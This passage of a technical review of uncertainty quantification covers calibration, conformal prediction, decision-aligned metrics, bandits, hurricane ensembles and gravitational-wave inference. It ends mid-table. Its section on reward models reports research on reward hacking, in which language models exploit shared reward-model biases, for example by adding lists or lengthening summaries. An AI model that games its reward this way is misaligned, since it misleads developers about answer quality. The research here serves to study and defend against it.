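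Temperature scaling leaves the order of the classes unchanged, so it does not affect accuracy, but it can change decisions. If it raises a failure probability from 0.04 to 0.11, an engineer with a threshold of 0.05 will now inspect the machine. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, the temperature-scaled adapter had an accuracy of 44.4% on engineering questions, against 41.2% for the ordinary adapter. Scaling cannot cause this 3.2-point difference, so it must come from other variation. The Bayesian adapter's shortfall of 3.7 points on the same questions is only slightly larger, so it may also be noise.

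T comes from familiar data, so it may not suit other data. Ovadia and colleagues found that scaling reduced the median calibration error on distorted CIFAR-10 images from 0.127 to 0.049. On the worst quarter of the distortions, however, the error was at least 0.180, compared with 0.110 for the ensemble. On shifted advertisements, scaling worsened both the calibration error and the Brier score.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that adding a few images unrelated to the task, such as photographs of textures, to the calibration data made a single model's calibration more robust under shift. For an ensemble, calibrating each member before averaging and leaving out the unrelated images worked better. Newer methods designed for shifted data did not necessarily improve on simpler ones.

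A single constant also cannot correct opposite errors in different regions, so the method of Heiss and colleagues adds a second constant that scales the disagreement between ensemble members. Suppose two members give an unfamiliar input scores of 3 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.95 and 0.73, with an average of 0.84. If the second constant doubles each score's distance from their mean, the scores become 4 and 0, and the average probability falls to 0.74. On a familiar input where both members give a score of 2, the scores stay the same. With this correction, an ensemble of five could outperform a temperature-scaled ensemble of up to 50. The method still relies on the members disagreeing more on unfamiliar inputs, which they did only some of the time in the coronavirus experiment.

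### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the model's own intervals with intervals based on its past errors. It works with any model, Bayesian or not:

1. Set aside n labelled cases that the model did not train on.
2. Compute the size of the model's error on each one.
3. Sort the errors and take the one at position (n + 1) × coverage, rounded up.
4. Give each new prediction an interval that extends that far on both sides.

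With 99 calibration cases and a coverage target of 90%, the interval's half-width is the 90th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 12 days, every prediction of a machine's remaining life gets an interval of plus or minus 12 days.

The proof uses the same ranking argument as simulation-based calibration. If the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, then the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the sorted list. With probability 90% it is among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the outcome. The argument does not require the model to be right or the posterior to be accurate. A bad model has larger errors and therefore gets wider intervals.

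The 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets and new cases. With 99 calibration cases, the actual coverage varies around 90% from set to set, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. Coverage can also differ between groups. If heavily and lightly loaded machines are equally common, coverage of 81% for one group and 99% for the other still satisfies the guarantee. Dividing each error by the model's uncertainty estimate before sorting gives harder cases wider intervals, but how well this works depends on how good those estimates are.

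The guarantee fails when the data are not exchangeable. Suppose the 99 errors come from three machines, with 33 identical errors from each. The 90th smallest error then comes from the worst of the three. A fourth machine has a one in four chance of being worse still, so coverage on a new machine is 75%. Coverage also falls under distribution shift. If errors follow a bell curve and their spread doubles after the model goes into use, a 90% interval covers only about 59% of outcomes. The user could recompute the interval with labelled data from the new conditions, but often lacks such data.

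In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, conformal intervals had close to the intended 90% coverage on the energy and Kin8nm datasets but fell well short on concrete and yacht as the training set grew. These results are consistent with the theorem, because it averages over random choices of test cases, whereas the study kept one test set for each dataset. Intervals from an ordinary network that estimated its own variance covered almost none of the outcomes.

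An interval with the right coverage may still not be useful, just as a calibrated forecast may be uninformative. For classifiers, conformal prediction returns a set of classes instead of an interval, and a set that lists nearly every class will usually contain the correct one but is not very informative. Heiss and colleagues found that their two-constant correction made these sets up to 20% smaller at the same coverage, so better probabilities are still valuable when the conformal step provides the coverage.

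## Experiments scored by the decisions that follow

A user who acts on predictions needs the model whose actions lead to the lowest loss, and the usual scores may not identify it. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) tested how closely common scores match the payoffs of decisions. The fleet in which half of the machines fail with probability 0.10 and half with probability 0.01 shows how scores and payoffs can differ. The table lists the scores of the three earlier forecasts alongside the average loss per machine, for an inspection cost of 1 and two possible failure costs.

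| Forecast for heavy and light load | Calibration error | Brier score | Loss if a failure costs 20 | Loss if a failure costs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.055 and 0.055 | 0 | 0.0520 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 0.10 and 0.01 | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 0.15 and 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.0512 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

When a failure costs 20, the threshold is 0.05. The forecast of 0.15 and 0.01 has the worst calibration error but leads to the same inspections as the exact forecast. When a failure costs 8, the threshold is 0.125, and the same forecast triggers inspections that are not worth their price. The ranking of the models depends on the costs, so any single score must weight the possible costs in some way.

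### The error costs behind a score

Schneider and colleagues call a metric decision-aligned with a family of decision problems if, for some weighting of those problems, it ranks models exactly as their average payoff does, including ties. The simplest family consists of yes-or-no decisions, with costs scaled so that a false alarm costs c and a missed event costs 1 − c. The Bayes-optimal rule is then to act whenever the event's probability is above c. In the inspection example, a needless inspection costs 1 and a missed failure costs 19 more than an inspection would have, so c = 1/(1 + 19) = 0.05.

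Suppose the event happens and the model gave it a probability of p. Users with c below p acted and lose nothing, while users with c above p did not act and lose 1 − c. Adding up these losses, with a weight w(c) for each value of c, gives

weighted loss = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, from c = p to c = 1

If w(c) is 2 for every c, the integral is (1 − p)², the Brier score. If w(c) is 1 / (c(1 − c)), it is −log p, the log loss. The same weights also give these two scores for cases without the event. Accuracy corresponds to putting all the weight on c = 0.5.

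Schneider and colleagues call all three weightings pathological. Accuracy always treats the two errors as equally harmful. The Brier score gives all values of c equal weight, although in many applications a missed event does far more harm than a false alarm. The log score's weight grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1, where one kind of error does almost no harm and always acting or never acting works nearly as well as using a forecast. The log score puts slightly more weight on thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01 than on those between 0.1 and 0.5.

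The label seems too harsh for the log score. Its weight grows without limit as c approaches 0, but the loss from a false alarm shrinks in proportion, so their product stays finite. The log score also emphasises the low thresholds used by an engineer who guards against one-in-a-thousand disasters. The criticism is fairer for a user whose threshold lies between 0.05 and 0.5.

The calibration error does not correspond to any weighting. The total loss from yes-or-no decisions is a sum with one term for each case, so whether changing one forecast reduces the loss cannot depend on the other forecasts. The effect of a change on the calibration error can depend on them. Suppose two machines share a bin that covers 0.4 to 0.6, and one of them fails. If the second machine's forecast is 0.55, raising the first machine's forecast from 0.45 to 0.55 increases the error from 0 to 0.05. If the second machine's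 forecast is 0.45, the same change reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.

The paper instead proposes a prior-weighted utility metric, which starts from an explicit weighting. For yes-or-no decisions, the researchers chose a weighting curve that peaks at c = 0.1 and has 90% of its weight between 0.033 and 0.364. Within that range, a missed event counts 1.7 to 29 times as much as a false alarm. Averaging the loss over this curve gives a proper scoring rule that is decision-aligned by construction. Other metrics of this type cover choosing the best few items from a large pool and predicting only when the model is sure enough.

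### Benchmarks, a wind farm and two loan markets

Schneider and colleagues trained ten classifiers on five datasets and ten regression models on five others, ranging from linear models and random forests to a deep ensemble. They ranked the models by each metric and by payoff, and compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation. Over 100 repetitions, the rankings from their own metrics agreed best with the payoff rankings. When the task was to choose a few items or to abstain from uncertain predictions, the rankings from most conventional metrics showed little or no agreement with the payoff rankings.

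This result partly follows from the setup, because the researchers drew the costs for the payoffs from the same curves that define their metrics. They therefore repeated the test with costs from other curves. For yes-or-no decisions, they moved the curve's peak from 0.1 to as high as 0.9, and their metric remained among the best.

The wind-power study took its payoffs from electricity trading rather than designing them to suit the metrics. The operator of a Belgian wind farm offers electricity for each hour of the next day and settles any shortfall or surplus at a separate price. The models learned from data for June to November 2024 and forecast the farm's output for December. The table gives the median correlation between each metric's ranking of the models and their ranking by trading income, with the range that contains 90% of the results when the researchers resampled the 31 days.

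| Metric | Median correlation with income | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| Calibration error | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| Largest calibration gap | −0.24 | −0.56 to 0.16 |
| Error after deferring uncertain cases | −0.07 | −0.42 to 0.38 |
| Detection of large errors | 0.07 | −0.38 to 0.56 |
| Prior-weighted utility, first version | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
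| Prior-weighted utility, second version | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

Every interval includes zero, so the data do not show that any metric predicts income. Ten models form 45 pairs, and a correlation of 0.16 means that the metric and income rank about 58% of those pairs in the same order, against 50% by chance. The paper describes the alignment of its own metrics as stable and positive, but the intervals do not support this. The intervals also come from one farm in one month, so they leave out the variation between farms and seasons.

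The bids may not have depended on the models' uncertainty. The rule shifts each bid away from the expected output by √(α − forecast variance), where α is a limit on risk. The lowest possible α is the forecast variance, and Schneider and colleagues set α 1% of the way from there to its highest possible value. If they did this separately for each forecast, as their formulas imply, the variance cancels. The shift is then a tenth of the gap between the expected output and the farm's capacity, and the experiment tests only the average forecast.

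In the credit study, approving a loan that defaults costs 75% of the credit line, and refusing a good customer costs the lost profit. The metric for yes-or-no decisions agreed best with the payoffs, averaged over two datasets, even though the thresholds in one dataset differed greatly from the assumed curve. In the lending study, the lender spent a budget of 15,000 on the loans with the highest predicted chance of repayment, and the metric for choosing a few items came second. The evidence for prior-weighted metrics is promising on loans and inconclusive on electricity. A user who knows the costs can compute the payoff on held-out data directly, without a general-purpose metric.

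### Bandits and the feedback between beliefs and data

In all these tests, the data stay the same whatever the user decides. In a contextual bandit, the user sees a new case at each step, chooses an action and observes the reward for that action only. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. Thompson sampling is a standard way to use a posterior in this setting:

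1. Sample one parameter setting from the posterior.
2. Take the action that would be best if that setting were true.
3. Observe the reward, update the posterior and repeat.

Each action is then chosen about as often as it is likely to be the best, so the model explores until it is confident. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) used this method to compare approximate posteriors. The table gives the regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random. The average rank covers all the problems and all the tuned versions of each method, with random choice last at 51.

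| Method | Average rank | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Financial | Jester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, exact posterior | 13.9 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 61.9 |
| Network, Bayesian last layer | 22.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 | 75.4 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | 22.4 | 5.6 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 9.2 | 73.4 |
| Plain network | 28.7 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 12.7 | 69.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 30.5 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 30.7 | 17.6 | 66.2 |
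| Mean-field variational | 39.8 | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 22.6 | 71.4 |

The linear model had the best average rank, although it is too simple for some of the problems. Its posterior is exact and updates after every step. The Bayesian last layer applies the same kind of exact update to features learned by a network. Variational inference did poorly mainly because it had too little time to converge between actions. Riquelme and colleagues applied it to a linear model and found that more training steps helped far more than replacing the mean-field solution with the exact posterior would have.

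In a simulated linear problem, Thompson sampling had less regret with an approximation that understated each parameter's variance, as mean-field inference does, than with the exact posterior. With an approximation that had the right variance for each parameter but no correlations, it had far more regret than with the exact posterior when there were many parameters. Ignoring a strong positive correlation greatly overstates the variance of the difference between two parameters, so Thompson sampling keeps acting on combinations of parameter values that the data have ruled out.

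Closeness to the posterior can also be misleading in a bandit. A method that gets stuck on one poor action collects data about that action only, and soon agrees with the exact posterior given those data. Its regret is still large, because an exact posterior would have led to different data. Riquelme and colleagues designed a problem to provoke this failure. Cases are random points in a disc, and one safe action always gives a reward of about 1.2. Near the rim, one of the other four actions, depending on the quadrant, gives about 50. If the rim starts at 95% of the radius, it contains about 10% of the cases. Ensembles, dropout and plain networks mostly kept choosing the safe action, and had almost ten times more regret than the Bayesian last layer.

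### Scoring several predictions together

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) investigated which held-out score predicts regret in *The Neural Testbed*. They generated random classification problems from small neural networks with two inputs and trained each method on up to 1,000 examples. They then scored each method's predictions for single labels and its joint predictions for ten labels. The table gives the excess log loss over a forecaster who knows the true process, so lower is better.

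| Method | One label | Ten labels together |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Mean-field variational | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| SGLD | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods perform almost equally well when scored on one label, but two of them are clearly better when scored on ten. A random prior function is a fixed, untrained network added to each ensemble member. Each member is trained so that the sum fits the data. Away from the data, the members' predictions differ because their random functions differ. Without these functions, the ensemble was hardly better than a single network.

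Osband and colleagues then ran bandits for 50,000 steps with 1,000 actions, each described by 50 numbers. A method's ten-label score correlated strongly with its regret, but its one-label score did not correlate significantly. The pattern held for other network widths and activation functions. SGLD was too slow to include in the bandits, which require constant model updates. All these problems are artificial, and the researchers tuned each method partly on the ten-label score.

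Later work looked for good joint predictions with less computation. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) adds a small network, the epinet, to a conventional one. The paper reports that this gives better joint predictions on the testbed than the other methods, including ensembles with prior functions, and takes less computation. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out that the linearised Laplace approximation gives joint predictions without further work, because it is a Gaussian distribution over functions.

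Bayesian optimisation uses such a distribution to search for the best design when each trial is expensive. Suppose the best result so far is 10, and the model predicts 9.5 for one new design, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 9 for a second, with a standard deviation of 2. The chance of beating 10 is 0.6% for the first and 31% for the second, so the second should be tried next despite its lower prediction. A method that reported half the correct standard deviation for the second design would put its chance at 16% and cut its expected improvement from 0.40 to 0.08. The search could then settle too early on familiar designs.

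*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* describes BALD, an active learning method that selects examples by mutual information, as suboptimal when the aim is prediction. Results also depend on the model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which choosing examples by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing at random. The ensemble members were copies of one language model with different fine-tuning, and their disagreement was only weakly related to their errors.

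### Reward models for language models

The models in that experiment were reward models, which developers use to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score r so that

probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

The developers then train the language model to give answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model. This process finds answers that the reward model overrates, a failure called reward hacking. A common defence is to train several reward models and lower an answer's score when they disagree. The last two answers in the table should have a score of 1.

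| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Overrated by one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | −1.0 |
| Overrated by all models | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Subtracting the standard deviation removes the error of a single model but has no effect on an error that all five share. The scores also need a common zero point. A reward model that adds 5 to every answer to a question predicts the same preferences as before, but would seem to disagree with the others. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore trained each model to keep the average of the two scores in a pair close to zero.

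In one experiment, researchers pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when each chose the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half of the time. The disagreement grew as training moved the language model away from its starting point.

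In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers generated several summaries for each post and kept the one with the highest score. A larger reward model preferred this summary to an ordinary one in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model did the scoring, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with an ensemble whose members differed in pretraining. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' scores, which usually did about as well as penalising disagreement. Using the lowest score of any member, the counterpart of the cautious rule for avoiding harm, did worse overall. Most of the gain therefore came from averaging rather than from using disagreement as a warning.

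Shared errors remained in every ensemble. In the human comparison data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers contained them. Summaries became twice as long when the reward measured quality, and became shorter and included fewer numbers when it measured factual accuracy. Coste and colleagues had reached more optimistic conclusions in an earlier 2023 study, but they used artificial preference labels and only ensembles whose members differed in fine-tuning.

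*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains why adding members does not help. It proves that training against a growing ensemble converges to the policy for the members' average reward. This is the right policy if the members are unbiased, but if they share a bias, it is the policy for the biased reward. Suppose each member's error has a shared part and an individual part, both with a standard deviation of 1. Disagreement between members shows only the individual part. The total error has a standard deviation of 1.41 for one member and 1.10 for the average of five, and no number of members can reduce it below 1.

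*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces each score with a distribution and derives an adjusted reward, either by averaging over the uncertainty or by planning for a bad case within a limited distance of that distribution. If the distribution is Gaussian, the bad case lowers the score by a multiple of the standard deviation or of the variance, depending on how one limits the distance. This derivation gives the penalty a theoretical justification, but the quality of the adjustment depends on how accurate the distribution is.

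*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to obtain that distribution: two kinds of ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, and a Bayesian last layer with a Laplace approximation. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but worse than an ensemble on one of three training datasets. Model size and the starting model mattered most. Methods that train only a small addition to a fixed language model did much better when that model had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The study evaluated the uncertainty estimates but trained no language model against these rewards, so it does not show which method prevents reward hacking.

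An alternative is to penalise an answer's distance from familiar answers instead of disagreement between reward models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how far an answer's internal representation h lies from those of the answers before reinforcement learning, with a penalty of the form √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h), where Σ is the covariance of the earlier representations. If their variance is 4 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a shift of 1 adds a penalty of 0.5 in the first direction and 10 in the second. The penalty can flag an answer on which all reward models agree. It may still miss the growth in lists, because 8% of the original answers contained one and no single list looks unusual.

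### Asking a human

A system can also abstain and pass the case to a person. In selective prediction, the system's loss is the squared error if it predicts a number and a fixed λ if it abstains. The Bayes act is to predict if the predictive variance is at most λ. For example, if the standard deviation of a machine's remaining life is 10 days, the variance is 100, and the system should abstain if λ is less than 100.

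For yes-or-no decisions, uncertain cases are not always the ones to refer to an expert. Suppose an expert can tell the engineer for certain whether a machine will fail. Asking adds q to the loss, and the engineer then inspects only the machines that would fail. If the failure probability is p, the expected loss is q + p, compared with 20p for skipping the inspection or 1 for inspecting without asking the expert.

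| Cost of asking | Ask if the failure probability is between |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% and 90% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% and 50% |
| 0.9 | 4.7% and 10% |
| Above 0.95 | Never |

The expert is worth the most, 0.95, at p = 0.05, where both actions have the same expected cost. At p = 0.5, where the entropy is highest, the expert is worth only 0.5, because the engineer already knows that an inspection is justified. A system that referred the cases with the highest entropy to the expert would spend the expert's time on cases where it is less valuable.

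Common metrics are weak measures of how well a model supports such choices. Schneider and colleagues prove that the log score is aligned with selective prediction only if all variances stay above some minimum, and that it then weights each cost of asking, λ, in proportion to 1/λ². Costs between 1 and 2 get ten times as much weight as costs between 10 and 20, so the log score favours models that do well when the cost of asking is very low. Mean squared error ignores the variance and corresponds to a system that can never ask.

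*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses its response by the type of uncertainty. It automates cases with little uncertainty, collects more data if epistemic uncertainty is high, asks a human if aleatoric uncertainty is high, and abstains if both are high. It measures epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement among five small prediction heads, and aleatoric uncertainty with a separate output trained to predict how much human annotators disagree. On restaurant reviews, this output's correlation with the annotators' disagreement was 0.74, against 0.35 for a deep ensemble. The epistemic estimate's correlation with the system's errors was only 0.25, against 0.20 for the ensemble. On a dataset of emotions, the new system's two correlations fell to 0.18 and 0.09.

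The four-way rule leaves out the cost of asking a human, so it does not determine how uncertain a case must be before a human should see it. It also assumes that the human can resolve the ambiguity. If the expert in the inspection example knew only which setting was true, the advice would be worth 0.36 instead of 0.93 for the machine with a failure probability of 0.067. Advice from an expert with no information beyond the model's would be worth nothing, however uncertain the case.

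## Evidence from systems in use

In early 2020, Wenzel and colleagues observed that nobody had publicised a deployment of Bayesian neural networks in industry. Since then, a related method has come into public use in weather forecasting. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) consults a Google DeepMind model that gets part of its uncertainty from a deep ensemble, and forecasters can check each forecast against the storm within days.

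Unlike benchmarks, a record of this kind includes storms that occur after training has ended, weather that changes in ways no researcher designed, and people who evacuate or stay because of the forecasts. But it cannot show what people would have decided with another method, because forecasters look at many models and then issue one warning.

### How the hurricane model produces its forecasts

Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, describe the model, WeatherNext Cyclones. It takes estimates of the global atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and feeds each prediction back in until it reaches 15 days. One such run is a member of the ensemble. The members differ for two reasons:

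- At every step, the model draws 32 random numbers and uses them to adjust layers throughout the network. This noise stands for what the coarse picture of the atmosphere leaves out, so it represents aleatoric uncertainty.
- The researchers trained four networks of about 180 million parameters each from different random starts. A member uses the same network for its whole run, and the differences between the four represent epistemic uncertainty.

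The forecast probability that a storm will hit a town is the share of ensemble members in which it does. A 50-member forecast takes 12 or 13 members from each network (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026, *Supplementary Information*). For 2026, Google DeepMind raised the number of members to 1,000, about 250 from each network.

Alet and colleagues forecast the weather by Monte Carlo, but their method is at most partly posterior sampling. They write the forecast as an average over a posterior for the network, and say they use four networks "informally to approximate Bayesian inference". The random numbers that perturb the network's weights represent randomness in the weather, not uncertainty about the weights. The networks are also trained to minimise the continuous ranked probability score rather than a negative log posterior, so there is no definite posterior that the four networks could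 be drawn from.

Adding members to the ensemble does not add networks, so it reduces the standard error only up to a point. Suppose the four networks' average forecasts of a storm's position have a standard deviation of 40 km, and forecasts from the same network have a standard deviation of 100 km. With 50 members, the standard error of the ensemble's average is √(40²/4 + 100²/50) = 24 km. With 1,000 members it is 20 km, and adding more members cannot bring it below 20 km.

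Adding networks takes a lot of compute. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, report that each network took about three days and 490 chip-days to train. One of their networks produced unstable forecasts on validation data, so they discarded it and trained a replacement, which was sensible engineering but is not a step in Bayes' rule.

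The newest model, WeatherNext 3, is running operationally and uses two networks, which are fewer but larger than before. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) trained these networks with what they call epistemic dropout. During training, the members that the score compares share one random pattern of switched-off units, so the network cannot use the pattern to create spread. During forecasting, each member draws its own pattern at every step, which widens the spread. The wider spread compensates for a general problem, which is that a network learns how much spread suits its errors on the training data but makes larger errors on new data. Rasp and colleagues build on the interpretation of dropout as sampling from a family of networks, but they use it mainly to correct the spread.

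### The record of the average track

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) first used AI models in real-time operations in 2025. According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, the center tested the models with its partners, then forecasters began using them as guidance during the season as they gained experience.

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared the year's forecasts with the storms' actual paths. In the Atlantic, the center's official forecasts were off by an average of 37 km at 12 hours and 300 km at five days. They were more accurate than nearly every model, but the average track of DeepMind's ensemble was slightly more accurate than they were from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's average track did particularly well from 48 hours to five days ahead.

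The model kept its lead in 2026. Up to 6 September, it had a lower average track error across the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific than all other public guidance and the official forecasts, according to verification data in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

The effective sample sizes are smaller than the forecast counts. The center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, but the season had only 13 tropical storms, and successive forecasts for one storm share much of their error. The comparison also leaves out the first two storms, which came before DeepMind's forecasts were available. The official forecasts are not independent of the model, because the forecasters had seen its output.

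Alet and colleagues tested the model retrospectively on more storms, from 2023 and 2024. For each year, they trained it only on data up to the end of the previous year. Five days ahead, its average track was off by 230 km, compared with 370 km for the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The ECMWF ensemble was that accurate only up to about 3.75 days ahead.

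### Whether the spread matches the errors

All of these results concern the average track. Two ensembles can have the same average when the members of one lie within 10 km of each other and those of the other are scattered over 500 km, and only one of them can be right about the risk to a particular town. Forecasters test the spread with the spread–skill ratio:

spread–skill ratio = √(average variance of the members) / √(average squared error of the ensemble's average)

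The ratio of ensemble spread to forecast error should be 1 if the real storm behaves like one more member. Suppose the members and the real storm are independent draws from one distribution with variance v. The squared distance between the storm and the average of M members then has expected value v + v/M. The v/M term is the Monte Carlo error of the ensemble average. Alet and colleagues subtract it for storm positions, which leaves v. A ratio below 1 means that the ensemble is overconfident.

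For storm tracks, the ratio of spread to error in WeatherNext Cyclones was close to 1 at most lead times, about as good as in the European ensemble. WeatherNext Cyclones had both smaller errors and a narrower spread, so the ratios were similar. For intensity, meaning maximum wind speed, its spread was slightly too small, though much closer to its errors than in the two comparison ensembles. Its forecast probabilities of damaging winds were generally well calibrated but slightly overconfident for the strongest winds.

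An ensemble with a spread-to-error ratio of 1 can still seriously misstate the uncertainty for individual storms, because the ratio averages over storms. Suppose an ensemble has standard deviations of 100, 200 and 300 km for three storms, and its average track misses them by 300, 200 and 100 km. The root-mean-square spread and error are both 216 km, so the ratio is 1, even though the ensemble had the smallest spread for the storm with the largest error.

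Outside tests are less favourable to the spread of forecast tracks. *TCBench* (Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a DeepMind ensemble on storms from 2023. In the North Atlantic, its tracks were too tightly bunched at most lead times, and regions meant to contain the storm 70% of the time did so less often. If storm positions follow a two-dimensional normal distribution and the spread is 20% too small, a nominal 70% region contains the storm only 54% of the time.

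Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested DeepMind's general weather model, which has the same design but no special training on cyclones. They turned the storm positions forecast by the ensemble members into a smooth probability density and scored it at the storm's actual position. The model beat the European ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms from 2025. Its average log score was better by 0.93, so it typically gave the true position about 2.5 times the density. The study also found persistent calibration errors in the ensemble, and peak winds that were too weak.

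That study included only storms that reached hurricane strength, so it cannot show how often the model predicts storms that never form. It scored positions only in members that produced the storm, which averaged 79% of the model's members and 66% of the European ensemble's.

### The value of the forecasts for decisions

Alet and colleagues also estimated what the forecasts are worth to someone who can pay a cost C to prepare and avoid a loss L. The relative economic value is the share of the possible saving that a forecast delivers:

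relative economic value = (loss without a forecast − loss with it) / (loss without a forecast − loss with a perfect one)

In the fleet example, knowing the load cuts the average loss per machine from 1 to 0.60. With a perfect forecast, the operator would inspect only the 5.5% of machines that would fail, for an average loss of 0.055. Knowing the load therefore has a value of 0.40 / 0.945 = 0.42, meaning it achieves 42% of the reduction possible with a perfect forecast.

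For hurricane-force winds, the DeepMind ensemble had a higher value than the European one at every ratio of preparation cost to loss. Going from 50 to 1,000 members helped most when this ratio was low. At a ratio of 0.001, preparing is worthwhile once the probability reaches 0.1%, but the smallest nonzero probability 50 members can give is 2%. At that ratio, a 1,000-member forecast seven days ahead had a higher value than a 50-member forecast five days ahead.

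This measure does not test whether the probabilities are right, because Alet and colleagues report each user's value at whichever probability threshold works best, not at the threshold C/L. A model that doubled every small probability would get the same score, but an engineer who inspected whenever its probability exceeded C/L would inspect too often.

The closest thing to a comparison of methods is a simulation that added the model to the weighted averages of other models that forecasters rely on. Adding it reduced the error by 28% on average for tracks and by 6% for intensity. This shows that the model adds information, but the simulation measured forecast errors, not changes in warnings.

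Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025. Slides from NOAA show that the National Hurricane Center's forecast four days before landfall was only 20 km off. DeepMind's model was the best individual model for the storm's track, and was comparable to or slightly better than the official forecast. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) credits the model with helping the center predict the storm's rapid strengthening and its landfall. That is plausible, but the forecasters also had other guidance, and nobody knows what they would have issued without this model.

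### Importance weights as a check on each answer

Unlike hurricane forecasters, astronomers who infer the masses and position of two colliding stars from a gravitational wave (a faint ripple in space-time) never learn the true values. They also have little time, because the light from the collision fades. After two neutron stars merged in August 2017, telescopes took about 11 hours to find the light. An amortised network can return posterior draws within seconds, but its users need to know whether the draws for a particular event are accurate.

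Dax, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, check each answer with importance sampling:

1. Take many draws θ from the network's approximate posterior q(θ | D).
2. Give each draw the weight w = p(D | θ) p(θ) / q(θ | D).
3. Use the weights in every average.
4. Compute the sample efficiency, (average of w)² / (average of w²).

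If the network is exact, every weight equals p(D) and the efficiency is 100%. In the inspection example, suppose the network makes the error from the first section and gives C far too little probability.

| Setting | Prior × likelihood | Network's probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.006 | 0.65 | 0.0092 |
| B | 0.003 | 0.34 | 0.0088 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1000 |

The efficiency is 55%, which shows the engineer that the network is inaccurate. The weights also correct the failure probability, raising it from 0.034 to 0.067 on average. The corrected estimate is noisy, however, because only about ten of 1,000 draws are C. For estimating the failure probability, the 1,000 weighted draws are equivalent to about 110 independent ones, far fewer than the efficiency suggests.

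The check fails when the network wrongly gives a setting almost no probability. If it gave C a probability of 0.00001, 99% of batches of 1,000 draws would contain no C. In those batches, the weights of A and B would be nearly equal, the efficiency would be above 99%, and the estimate would be 0.03. The log score used to train amortised networks makes such omissions less likely. The weights are also calculated from the assumed likelihood, so they cannot reveal errors in the model of the stars or of the detector's noise.

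On 42 black-hole mergers, the median efficiency was about 10%, so 100,000 proposals were equivalent to roughly 10,000 independent draws. In *Real-time inference for binary neutron star mergers using machine learning*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2025) cut the time for a complete analysis of a neutron-star merger to one second. The draws in this work approximate a Bayesian posterior over the properties of the stars, not over a network's weights. The published tests used past or simulated signals, so they show that the check is fast enough for live alerts, but not how it performs in them.

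### Medical imaging

Two 2026 studies of medical images are at an earlier stage than routine clinical use. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) covers a mammogram study presented at a radiology conference that ended on 3 December 2026. The system in the study sorts the AI's predictions into three zones. Radiologists can rely on positive predictions in the first zone and negative predictions in the second, and should use their own judgement in the third.

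| Reading | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 61.7% | 66.4% |
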